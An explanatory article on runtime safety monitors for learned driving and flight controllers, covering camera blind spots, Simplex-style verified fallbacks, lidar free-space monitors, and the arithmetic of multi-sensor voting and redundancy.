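# Independent external monitoring of learned controllers: can separate sensors catch what an AI system's own perception misses?

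## Learned controllers, blind spots and monitors: the basic concepts

A learned controller is a control system whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Car makers use learned neural-network controllers for driving, and aviation researchers are testing them on tasks such as finding the runway during landing. These controllers usually begin with perception, which turns camera images or other sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, such as where the lane runs, which objects are vehicles and how far away they are. Every later stage relies on this description, so engineers often add a monitor, a component that checks at run time whether the controller is failing and can raise an alarm or intervene.

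Suppose a self-driving car has one forward camera and a neural network that detects vehicles in its images. The car is heading west at 50 km/h, late on a clear afternoon, when the road bends and the sun shines straight into the lens. Another car has stopped in the lane ahead, but for a second and a half the middle of the image is nearly white and the network finds no vehicle in it. The braking logic has no fault, but the planning software treats the lane as empty and holds the speed, so the car travels another 21 metres before the image recovers. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states formally that a controller that is safe under perfect perception is not guaranteed to be safe when a neural network supplies the perception.

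In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) produced a very similar event in the driving simulator CARLA. When their simulated car turned into a low sun, glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the object detector, the widely used network YOLOv4, missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The pedestrian was in plain view before and after the turn. A blind spot is a kind of situation that a perception system misreads or misses without reporting an error. Low sun was a blind spot for this camera and network.

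### Why the failure is silent

Electronics usually leave some trace when they fail. A camera that loses power stops delivering frames, a corrupted message fails its checksum, a frozen program misses its deadline, and simple diagnostics catch all of these. When glare hides a car, the camera still delivers every frame on time, each frame is a valid image, and the network returns a list of objects in the usual format, but the car is missing from the list. Yang and Wang call this a silent failure, meaning a confident but wrong output with no crash, exception or error code for the rest of the system to act on. The detector broke the safety requirement in 31 of their 100 difficult scenarios, every time without any internal sign of it. Something similar seems to happen on real roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes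 crashes where Tesla's camera-only driving system did not detect conditions such as glare or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

The network's own confidence score is a weak guide to whether its output is correct. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a classifier's score commonly comes from softmax, a formula that rescales the raw outputs so that they add up to one. Softmax was not designed to measure how likely the network is to be right, and it often gives high values to wrong answers. When a detector misses an object, there may be no score to inspect, because it attaches scores to the objects it reports and discards candidates that fall below a threshold.

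Better training reduces blind spots but does not eliminate them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives two causes. The signal can be ambiguous, as with a distant object in fog. The model is also imperfect, because training data have gaps, annotators make mistakes, and statistical learning favours common cases over rare ones. Networks also learn coincidental patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

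None of this requires a broken part, and the right remedy depends on whether there is one. A second camera of the same model is a good remedy for dead pixels, but it is nearly useless against glare because the same sun shines into both lenses. Ferreira and colleagues therefore separate hardware defects in a sensor from changes in outside conditions such as snow, fog or sunset. They have another category for familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck, and say that backup sensors cannot deal with these cases. That is surely right for a spare camera feeding the same network, but a sensor that only measures distance would still detect something solid in the lane.

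Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, borrow three older categories from dependability engineering: physical faults, development faults and interaction faults. A defective lens is a physical fault, and a gap in the training set is a development fault. An interaction fault typically arises when someone operates the system outside its operational design domain, the conditions for which its designers intended it. The car in the glare could be an example of an interaction fault if the designers had excluded low sun, since the car should not have been driving itself, or of a development fault if they had included low sun, since the training was then inadequate. In both cases, diagnostics that look only for defective hardware would pass the camera.

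### What a monitor can read

A monitor can check a network using its inputs, its internal values, its outputs, or readings of the world from other sensors. Dario and colleagues built several of these types of monitor for one task, finding the runway in simulated images of a landing, so the differences between them are easy to follow.

Their input monitor measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in each image, and rejected any image in which one of these was at the extremes of the range found in the training images. A frame full of glare would very probably fail such a test. The method needs no information from the network, so it also cannot show whether the network would have processed the image correctly. Another of their monitors used values from inside the network. It recorded the range of values in the last layer before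 the output when the network was right, and rejected any detection whose values fell outside that range.

Yang and Wang's monitor checked the detector's output against the rule that it must find any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In the glare scenario, a pedestrian whom the software was already tracking vanished from the output without leaving the area, which broke the rule and set off the alarm. The monitor flagged 29 of the 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. This is a good result, but it comes from a simulator and from scenarios that the monitor's designers chose. In the two runs it missed, the network had consistently labelled the pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue, with high confidence, which satisfied the rule. The monitor would also miss the stopped car if glare were present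 from the moment the car came into range, because the detector would never report the car and nothing could vanish from the output.

Other sensors avoid that difficulty. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, paired a learned driving controller in simulation with a monitor that used lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. If the controller failed to brake inside the minimum safe distance from an obstacle, the monitor triggered emergency braking, regardless of how the controller's network interpreted the scene. However, it is hard to identify an object from distance alone. Ferreira and colleagues note that a laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and that a car that stopped for everything it sensed would be too cautious to be useful. Lidar also cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

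An internal monitor reads the controller's own inputs, internal values or outputs. An external monitor does not rely on the controller's perception and may have separate sensors, separate algorithms or both. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, call a monitor external whenever it is a separate component from the network, even if it reads only the network's own layers.

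### Four kinds of independence

A monitor can be separate from the controller in at least four ways. Sensor independence means that the monitor uses different sensors, preferably ones that work on a different physical principle. Algorithm independence means that the monitor reaches its judgement by a different method. Development independence means that another team builds the monitor and trains or tests it on data that the controller's team did not collect. Computing independence means that the monitor has its own processor and power supply, so that one blown fuse cannot disable both the monitor and the controller.

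A design can have any one of these and lack the rest. Yang and Wang's monitor checks hand-written rules, so its algorithm has nothing in common with a neural network, but all its information about the road comes from the camera it is supposed to check. It needs less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time, so engineers will be inclined to run it on the existing computer, which would leave it without computing independence as well.

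Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Ramanagopal and colleagues that takes the opposite approach, using two sensors and one method. It runs the same object detector on images from two cameras and treats a disagreement as a sign that the detector missed an object. If glare hides the stopped car from both cameras, the outputs agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

Sensors of a completely different kind can still measure the wrong thing. Dario and colleagues assumed satellite positioning and inertial sensors for one of their runway monitors, which checked whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone for which they had trained the network. When they added fog, blur or noise to the images, the position and attitude readings did not change, so this monitor could not detect the change in the images.

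Development independence is the easiest kind to overlook because wiring diagrams don't show it. If a team trains a lidar network on labels generated by the camera network, and the camera network regularly missed a type of trailer, the lidar network learns to miss it too, even though the sensors differ. For testing, the National Academies recommend that a separate team verify a learned system, with its own data requirements and data collection. The same reasoning applies to a monitor.

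Even with all four, two channels can still fail in the same situation, which is called a coincident failure. A channel is one complete path from sensing to a judgement or an action. If a single shared cause produces the coincident failure, such as fog thick enough to degrade both camera and lidar, it is a common-cause failure.

### Coverage, false alarms, delay and fallback

Coverage is the share of the controller's hazardous failures that the monitor both detects and averts. Terrosi and colleagues give a monitor that recognises an obstacle but brakes too late the same score as one that never recognises it.

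A false alarm is an alarm or intervention when the controller was acting safely. Coverage means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that brakes all the time has perfect coverage but never lets the car move. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* has to rule out that solution explicitly. The runway study shows the trade-off. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. With the positioning, input and internals monitors all on, undetected errors fell to 10.5%, so the monitors caught just under half. They also rejected a further 31.1% of all images on which the network had been right. Dario and colleagues consider that rate too high for a safety-critical system. These figures measure only detection, as single images cannot show whether a crew or an autopilot would have had time to act.

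Detection delay is the time between the start of the failure and the alarm, and its parts can be measured separately. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise a reduced-visibility condition after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Terrosi and colleagues set the limit for their simulated car at two seconds before the crash, based on its top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to detect the hazard and the braking distance. At that speed the car travels 28 metres in two seconds, and seven metres during each half second of delay.

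The fallback is the simpler controller or manoeuvre that takes over after an alarm. Yang and Wang list a controlled emergency stop, a switch to a plain backup controller without AI, and a milder response in which the car slows down, leaves a longer gap and asks the driver to take over. When the fallback is verified and a monitor hands control to it from an unverified controller before safety is lost, the arrangement is called runtime assurance. A good fallback is often hard to find. Ferreira and colleagues observe that it is difficult to design a simple controller for a car or a drone that does not also depend on learned perception, so the usual choices are hard braking or handing control to a person.

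These quantities come together in a short sum, which Terrosi and colleagues give as the basis of the usual safety reasoning:

accident rate = rate of hazardous failures × (1 − coverage)

Suppose a controller gets into a hazardous failure 100 times per million kilometres. A monitor that averts 90% of these failures leaves 10 accidents. Raising its coverage to 99% leaves 1, the same improvement as making the controller ten times safer. Now suppose that 5 of the 100 failures happen in dense fog, where the monitor is also blind, and that it averts 99% of the other 95. All 5 failures in fog and about 1 of the others then end in accidents, for a total of about 6 instead of the 1 expected from 99% coverage. The failures in fog are only 5% of all failures but cause about 5 of the 6 accidents. Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the fraction of failures the monitor misses gives the correct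 accident rate, but engineers cannot estimate these two factors separately, because the monitor's coverage depends on which kinds of failure the controller produces.

It also leaves out false alarms, which can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose the monitor makes ten judgements a second and wrongly flags a safe situation once in a million times. At an average of 50 km/h, a million kilometres takes 20,000 hours, or 720 million judgements. The monitor would therefore raise about 720 false alarms over a distance in which the controller failed 100 times. If the fallback is hard braking, some of those false alarms may cause rear-end collisions.

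### Where the disagreement lies

There is little disagreement over these definitions, but people differ over what to build. Some engineers want a monitor that is small enough to verify completely and has the authority to overrule the controller. Others prefer several sensors of different physical kinds, each sufficient on its own to keep the vehicle safe. A third approach has the perception system monitor its own performance. Sceptics of all three argue that nobody may simply assume that separate channels fail independently. Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can at least partly answer: how often different networks and sensors fail on the same situations, whether a perception system can detect its own blindness from its own data, how much a safety argument (the documented reasoning that a system is safe enough to operate) may rely on the monitor, whether the monitor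 still works when someone tampers with the sensors, and how much false alarms, late alarms and poor fallbacks reduce the benefit.

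## The case for a small verified monitor that can overrule the controller

Nobody can currently prove that a large neural network will drive a car safely on every image it may receive. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception Simplex* that verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so in practice the computation can become impossibly long as the network grows. Successful verifications have covered only small sets of inputs. Supporters of a small verified monitor therefore propose to leave the learned controller unverified and verify only a simple monitor, which checks whether the controller's next command could lead to an unavoidable crash, and a simple fallback, which takes over if it could. If both proofs hold, the vehicle will stay safe whatever command the learned controller issues.

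The idea is older than learned controllers, because conventional control software can also be too complex to verify. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) described formal verification of all the control software as often impractical. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight control program written for it and a secondary program based on the older 747. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha turned such arrangements into a general principle, which he called using simplicity to control complexity. Crenshaw's (2008) dissertation summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

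A second complex controller would not achieve the same thing. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that engineers would still have to show that the controllers are safe, and that one cause could disable both. They add that it is unclear what the car should do when the controllers disagree. With a verified monitor and fallback, the verified part overrules the unverified one whenever they disagree.

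### How the Simplex architecture works

The standard design of this type is the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* as a way to install new control software that might contain errors while a machine is running. They demonstrated it on a plasma process used to make semiconductors. In today's versions, a learned controller takes the place of the untested upgrade.

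Simplex has an unverified advanced controller for normal operation, a verified baseline controller on standby, and a decision module that chooses which one controls the machine. In a self-driving car, these would be the learned controller, the fallback and the monitor.

Engineers first define a safe set, which contains every state of the machine that breaks no safety rule. A state is a list of quantities such as position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. For a car, the safe set could be all states in which it is not touching anything. The monitor must intervene before the car is about to leave this set. A car doing 50 km/h five metres behind a stationary truck is still in the safe set, but it can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision.

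The monitor therefore uses a smaller set, the recoverable set: the states from which the fallback is guaranteed to keep the machine safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in control. If f(s, u) is the state that follows when the machine executes command u in state s, and β(s) is the fallback's command in state s, then f(s, β(s)) must be in the recoverable set R whenever s is. If the fallback only brakes, R contains the states in which the braking distance, v²/(2a) for speed v and deceleration a, is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

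This set determines the switching condition. At every time step, the learned controller proposes a command u, and the monitor computes f(s, u), the state that u would lead to. If that state is outside R, the monitor discards the command and gives control to the fallback. The machine has not executed the bad command, so it is still inside R and the fallback's guarantee applies. The same reasoning holds at every later step and requires no information about how the learned controller works.

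If the machine's behaviour is predictable, the monitor can find f(s, u) by simulating one step. Otherwise it can compute every state the machine could reach within the step and switch if any lies outside R. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives a test that needs less computation from a barrier certificate, a function that marks a boundary the machine cannot cross while the fallback is in control. In experiments on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, the monitor using this test switched only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

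After the handover, the fallback only has to keep the machine safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex, because engineers don't have to build a fallback that can do everything the main controller does. Phan and colleagues simulated an extreme case, an artificial pancreas in which a network sets the insulin dose for a diabetic patient. Their fallback turns the pump off, because the device cannot counteract an excessive dose.

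In the original design, the advanced controller then stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues added an automatic return, with a stricter condition than the handover's so that control does not flip back and forth. They tested it on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, by their formulas, the fallback takes over when the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, and the network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

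### A braking example

Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s², and 0.3 seconds pass between the sensor reading and the start of braking. The distance it needs is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car travels 4.2 metres during the delay and 16.1 metres while braking, about 20 metres in total. At 100 km/h it travels 8.3 metres during the delay and 64.3 metres while braking, about 73 metres in total. Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay but quadruples the braking distance.

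The monitor's sensor must therefore reliably detect obstacles at least 20 metres ahead at 50 km/h and at least 73 metres ahead at 100 km/h. If it detects them only within 30 metres, a car travelling at 100 km/h will hit a stationary vehicle at about 81 km/h, however well the monitor and the fallback work. To stop within 30 metres, the car would have to stay below about 62 km/h.

The proof also depends on the assumed deceleration. If damaged brakes manage only 2 m/s², the car needs 52 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and a monitor that still assumes 6 m/s² will intervene 32 metres too late. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, explains more generally that Simplex deals well with software failures, but a physical failure can change how the machine responds to commands, and the original design may no longer work.

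### Neural Simplex, shielding and black-box Simplex

The neural Simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in control. The learned controller keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not execute them. A simulation predicts the effect of each command, and the training algorithm heavily penalizes any that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set.

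Their rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points, and the time under the fallback yielded about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, those counts were 8 and 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the task was much easier than driving on an unfamiliar road.

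Shielded reinforcement learning adds a similar guard to a network that learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Phan and colleagues, engineers derive the shield from a formal safety rule and a model of the system, and the shield corrects any action that would break the rule. The method requires a finite number of states and actions, so engineers must first divide continuous quantities such as speed and distance into steps.

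Phan and colleagues also found that a network can learn badly when such a guard corrects its actions during training. They trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum and replaced every unrecoverable action with a recoverable one, so the networks never experienced the consequences of their mistakes. When they tested these networks without the guard, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that had instead been penalized for such actions completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The researchers compared their own versions of the two training methods on a simple task, so the size of the gap may differ in other systems. The guard would still have prevented the accidents if left on, but it would have had to intervene constantly.

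Neural Simplex and shielding both require engineers to prove safety before the machine runs. For a complex machine, it can be very hard to design a fallback that allows such a proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement, so even the fallback can be an unverified neural network. The monitor always keeps a complete escape plan that it has already checked.

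For a car, the plan might be to steer to the side of the road and stop. At each step, the learned controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller adds further commands that should end in a state that stays safe forever, such as being parked. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the monitor stores it as the new plan and executes the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the plan it stored earlier. The machine therefore always follows a plan that the monitor has found safe, even if both controllers produce nonsense.

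Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighter jets flying towards each other from points around a circle. Their fallback used neural networks based on a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were designed for pairs of aircraft, and when three aircraft relied on them directly, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the black-box monitor set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet, and in a test with 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet.

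The main drawback is computing time. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor core had to simulate 15 aircraft in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time, and checking a 30-second plan would take about eight seconds, but the monitor had to choose a command every two seconds. The stored plan keeps the aircraft safe when a check is late, but the learned controller's new commands go unused.

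### Why the monitor only needs to find free space

Every version of the monitor in a car needs to know where the obstacles are, and the learned controller can fail at working that out. Supporters reply that the task is much easier for the monitor. The controller has to identify the things around it so that it can predict their movements and choose a sensible route. To avoid a collision, the monitor only has to check whether the space ahead is free.

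Bansal and colleagues give a short mathematical argument that the monitor needs the outline of the occupied space but not the type of each object in it. A trip is safe if the car reaches its destination and is never inside the area of any obstacle. This is the same as never being inside the combined area of all the obstacles, which has no object labels.

The monitor can also ignore other details. An obstacle's height matters only if the car can pass underneath, as with an overhead sign. The monitor does not have to detect cars behind a roadside wall, because a car that avoids the wall avoids them too. If the monitor places an obstacle too close, the car may brake needlessly, which has its own drawbacks, but if it places the obstacle too far away, the car may hit it. Engineers therefore need a strict limit only on overestimates of distance.

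Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian because it kept changing its classification of her. A monitor that only checked for occupied space would not have depended on that classification.

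Their own monitor finds obstacles with an existing lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering, which uses geometry rather than a neural network. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so in each direction it measures a column of points that runs outward along the ground and then up any obstacle. The algorithm calculates the slope between each point and the next. On flat ground the slope is near zero, and the algorithm treats a change of more than 10 degrees as the start of an obstacle.

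The rule is simple enough to analyse by hand. Suppose at least two laser beams hit a vertical obstacle. The slope is 0 degrees on the ground before it and 90 degrees between the two points on its surface. The slope in between, from the last ground point to the first obstacle point, can have any value, but one of the two changes must be at least 45 degrees, so the algorithm always detects the obstacle. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on whether the slope from the ground to that point exceeds 10 degrees. Bansal and colleagues extended the analysis to tilted surfaces, gaps under vehicles, sloping roads and small measurement errors, which let them calculate the lowest obstacle that the algorithm is certain to detect at each distance.

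The monitor compares the obstacles detected by lidar with the objects the learned system reports. If the learned system misses an obstacle that could be in the car's path before the car can stop, the monitor applies the brakes. If the learned system reports the obstacle but the planner still steers towards it, this version of the monitor does nothing.

Bansal and colleagues use the detection distance, the braking power and the delay to derive a maximum speed at which the car is guaranteed to stop before any stationary obstacle of a given height. For the rear of an ordinary car in their simulation, the limit was 17.7 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The lidar had a range of 100 metres in clear air, but this limit implies that it was certain to detect such a low target only within about 21 metres. They also assumed strong braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of only 0.01 seconds. With a delay of 0.3 seconds,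 as in the braking example, the limit would be about 56 km/h, which is fast enough for a city street but not for a motorway.

The researchers checked the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes, chosen at random from recordings published by Waymo, the robotaxi company. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, excluding any too close for the main lidar to judge. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of position, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle in two. The result is encouraging, but the researchers were judging their own detector, and the figures include the same vehicles in many successive frames. The test also contained no fog, rain or dust.

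The researchers then deleted the obstacle from the learned system's output in a driving simulator, in runs with different starting speeds and distances. Below the speed limit, the car with the monitor had the same outcomes as a car that braked immediately at the start of the run. Above the limit, it had more collisions than in that ideal case. The result supports the calculation, but the guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car, not vehicles that swerve into the lane or approach head-on.

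Braking may also be the wrong response. Törngren and colleagues note that stopping in a tunnel or in the left lane of a motorway could be dangerous, so they want a fallback that can also drive to the side of the road. That fallback has to detect the edge of the road and a gap in the traffic, as well as free space directly ahead. Each manoeuvre that engineers add makes the fallback more useful but also harder to verify.

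### The main objection: the guarantee assumes the true state

A monitor that calculates the switching condition perfectly will still fail if it is given the wrong state. In the opening example of the car in low sun, a monitor that got its distances from the same camera network would receive data showing an empty road, correctly calculate from that data that the car had plenty of room to stop, and leave the learned controller in charge.

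*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a paper on learned control of mobile phone networks, makes this objection in general form. Every published guarantee known to Al-Eryani assumes either that the monitor has the true state or that its errors are random and engineers can measure how often they occur. Neither assumption covers an attacker who tampers with the measurements. Phan and colleagues say that they assume full knowledge of the state, and add that reconstructing it from incomplete observations is error-prone.

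The objection is weaker when engineers can put a firm limit on the error. If a distance reading can be wrong by at most two metres, the monitor can subtract two metres from every reading and intervene earlier. Mehmood and colleagues did the equivalent for robots whose position and speed readings were slightly uncertain. Their monitor calculated every position the robots could reach, given that uncertainty, in about 1.5 milliseconds. But no reasonable safety margin would cover a vehicle that is missing from the output altogether. Bansal and colleagues developed their monitor because earlier versions of Simplex for cars dealt with uncertain measurements but not with gross perception failures like this.

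The solution relies on narrower assumptions about the lidar instead of assuming that the monitor has the true state. The most important is that any beam hitting something solid within range returns a signal strong enough to record. Engineers can test this assumption, and they know several ways it fails. Smoke, dust, fog and rain weaken the beam, and some surfaces are too reflective, too absorbent or too transparent to return it properly.

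The speed limit therefore also has to fall in bad weather. Bansal and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that lidar range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. A lidar that reaches 75 metres in clear air would reach 7.5 metres in haze and 0.75 metres in dense fog. With the delay and braking from the earlier example, the car could drive at no more than about 28 km/h in haze and 6 km/h in dense fog. These figures are rough, but they show how much the guarantee would slow the car in bad weather. The car also has to measure its lidar's current range, a problem Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

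A monitor can be verified even if it shares its sensors with the learned controller. On Phan and colleagues' rover, the network and the monitor used the same 32 distance sensors. The proof in *Perception Simplex* requires a separate algorithm, but it would still hold if the learned system used the same lidar. A dirty lidar window could then blind both, and it would also violate the assumption the proof depends on.

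Törngren and colleagues make it a design principle that the main controller and its supervisor should have no common causes of failure. Each has its own path from observing the surroundings to carrying out a manoeuvre. They reviewed the safety reports that General Motors and Waymo had published by 2018 and found that both companies duplicated critical systems and used different methods for perception and collision avoidance. The reports gave little detail about what the car does when the duplicated systems disagree.

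## The case for several different sensors, each sufficient alone

A verified monitor still depends on its sensor. The lidar monitor in *Perception Simplex* comes with a proof for obstacles it can detect, but in dense fog the car would have to drive at little more than walking speed for the proof to hold. Supporters of sensor diversity would rather give the car several complete channels, each able to keep it safe without the others and each using a sensor that works on a different physical principle. Glare that blinds a camera has almost no effect on a radar, so a radar channel can catch what the camera channel misses. Two channels that each fail rarely, and for unrelated reasons, should almost never fail together, and this argument from probability doesn't require a proof that any one channel is safe.

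### What each sensor measures and what defeats it

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from each direction. Of the three common sensors, only the camera can read a traffic light or a brake lamp. A single image does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from an object's apparent size, where the object meets the road, or the difference between two views. Darkness, glare, fog and a dirty lens degrade the image, and a pale trailer against a pale sky may leave no visible edge.

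Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of near-infrared laser light. A pulse takes about 333 nanoseconds to reach a car 50 metres away and return, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works at night, and low sun affects it much less than it affects a camera. It works less well in bad weather and on surfaces that return too little light, and these same weaknesses limit the monitor in *Perception Simplex*.

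Radar works similarly but uses radio waves. Car radars commonly operate at around 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres. A typical fog droplet is about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is about ten times the wavelength of lidar's light but hundreds of times smaller than the radar wavelength. Fog therefore scatters light strongly but lets most of the radar signal through. An approaching object also raises the frequency of the echo, so radar measures closing speed directly, while a camera or an ordinary lidar has to calculate it from successive positions.

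Radar's long wavelength limits how finely it can resolve angles. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is about 2 degrees, or 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. A basic radar may therefore be unable to tell a stopped car from a signpost beside the road. Drain covers and overhead signs also return strong echoes, and engineers have often filtered out stationary echoes to stop the car braking for them, but this can also filter out a stopped car.

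In low sun, the camera may miss a stopped car that lidar and radar still detect. In dense fog, the camera and lidar both do badly because they use light, and only radar still has a long range.

### Fused data or separate channels

Cars with several kinds of sensor have to combine their outputs. In early fusion, one network receives camera pixels, lidar points and radar echoes together and produces a single description of the surroundings. In late fusion, each kind of sensor has its own software that produces a list of objects, and a further step combines the lists. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes sensors that feed one shared model as complementary rather than redundant, because the car needs all of them to build that model. Mobileye makes driver-assistance systems and sells an alternative to this shared-model design.

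One channel can check another only if both estimate the same thing, such as whether a lane is empty. A stopped car might return a clear radar echo but be lost in a washed-out camera image. If the camera channel then reports an empty lane and the radar channel reports a car, the conflict is evidence that one of them is wrong. An early-fusion network given the same image and echo might output an empty lane, with no sign that its inputs had conflicted.

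Early fusion has the advantage of combining evidence that might be too weak for any one sensor to report. A faint echo, three lidar points and a dim shape in the image could together be good evidence of a pedestrian, but separate channels may each discard their part before it can be combined. An ideal fused network would also do at least as well as any vote between channels, since it has the same information.

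Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, argue in their slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that ordinary training will not produce this ideal network. In their artificial example, a network must work out a hidden value of plus one or minus one. Simulated radar and lidar inputs each give the value directly but are wrong with a small probability ε. The simulated camera input is just as accurate, but the network must multiply three numbers to get the value, which is much harder to learn.

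A network that has learned only the two easy inputs follows them when they agree and guesses when they conflict. Its error rate is then ε² + ½ × 2ε(1 − ε), which equals ε, so the second sensor brings no improvement. The camera could settle the conflicts, but they make up only about 2ε of the training examples, so the network gets little training in using it. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state as a theorem that if learning the camera alone takes time T, end-to-end training stays at an error of ε for a time of T/ε, which is a thousand times as long when ε = 0.001. Training the three systems separately and taking a majority vote easily brings the error down to the order of ε². The example shows that early fusion can waste a sensor, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real driving networks. Engineers could presumably reduce the problem by training on more examples where the sensors conflict.

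### The arithmetic of braking and voting

Suppose two channels fail independently and either can brake the car. Each misses a real hazard with probability p and calls for braking in a safe situation with probability q. The car fails to brake for a hazard only when both channels miss it, which has probability p². It brakes needlessly when either channel raises a false alarm, which has probability 2q − q², or almost 2q when q is small.

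A third channel allows a rule that requires two votes out of three. This rule misses a hazard if exactly two channels miss it, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, with probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³. The formula for false alarms is the same with q in place of p. With p and q both at 0.001, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule for braking | Missed hazards per million hazards | Needless braking per million safe situations |
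|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both of two | 1,999 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 |
| Any of three | 0.001 | 2,997 |

Two-out-of-three voting is the only rule here that greatly reduces both kinds of error, which is why engineers accept the need for a third channel. All these figures hold only if the channels' errors are independent, which sceptics dispute.

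The channels also have to be similarly good. Suppose a camera channel raises a false alarm in 1 safe situation in 10,000 and a lidar channel in 1 in 100. If either channel can trigger braking on its own, nearly all the needless braking comes from the lidar. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) write in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* that the channel with the lowest performance often determines how the whole system behaves. They consider it an open question whether anyone can build channels that are different enough and still comparable in quality.

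### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye divides its sensors into a camera channel and a channel that combines radar with lidar. Each channel builds its own complete model of the surroundings, and Mobileye applies its formal rules for safe distances, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, to each model separately. In 2020 the company was running two fleets of development cars, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar only. Shashua compares the design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment.

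Mobileye says that each channel senses all elements of the driving environment. However, the radar and lidar channel almost certainly cannot sense the state of a traffic light, so a car driving on that channel alone would need to get this information from another source.

Mobileye also claims that separate channels need far less testing. *True Redundancy* says that each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a car with early fusion would need hundreds of millions of hours for every software update. The 2020 article gives the same figure for separate channels but only "millions" for fusion, so Mobileye's estimates of the saving differ widely.

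A calculation with round numbers shows where the larger claim could come from. Suppose the target is at most one dangerous perception failure in 100 million hours. By a standard statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes a failure-free test about three times that long, so one fused system would need about 300 million hours of testing. If two channels fail independently, and each fails at most once in 10,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is at most 1 in 100 million. Each channel then needs only about 30,000 hours of failure-free testing.

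The saving comes entirely from multiplying the two failure rates. On a page about its safety methodology, Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. Testing each subsystem separately cannot show that the probabilities can be multiplied, because such tests don't measure how often both would miss the same object.

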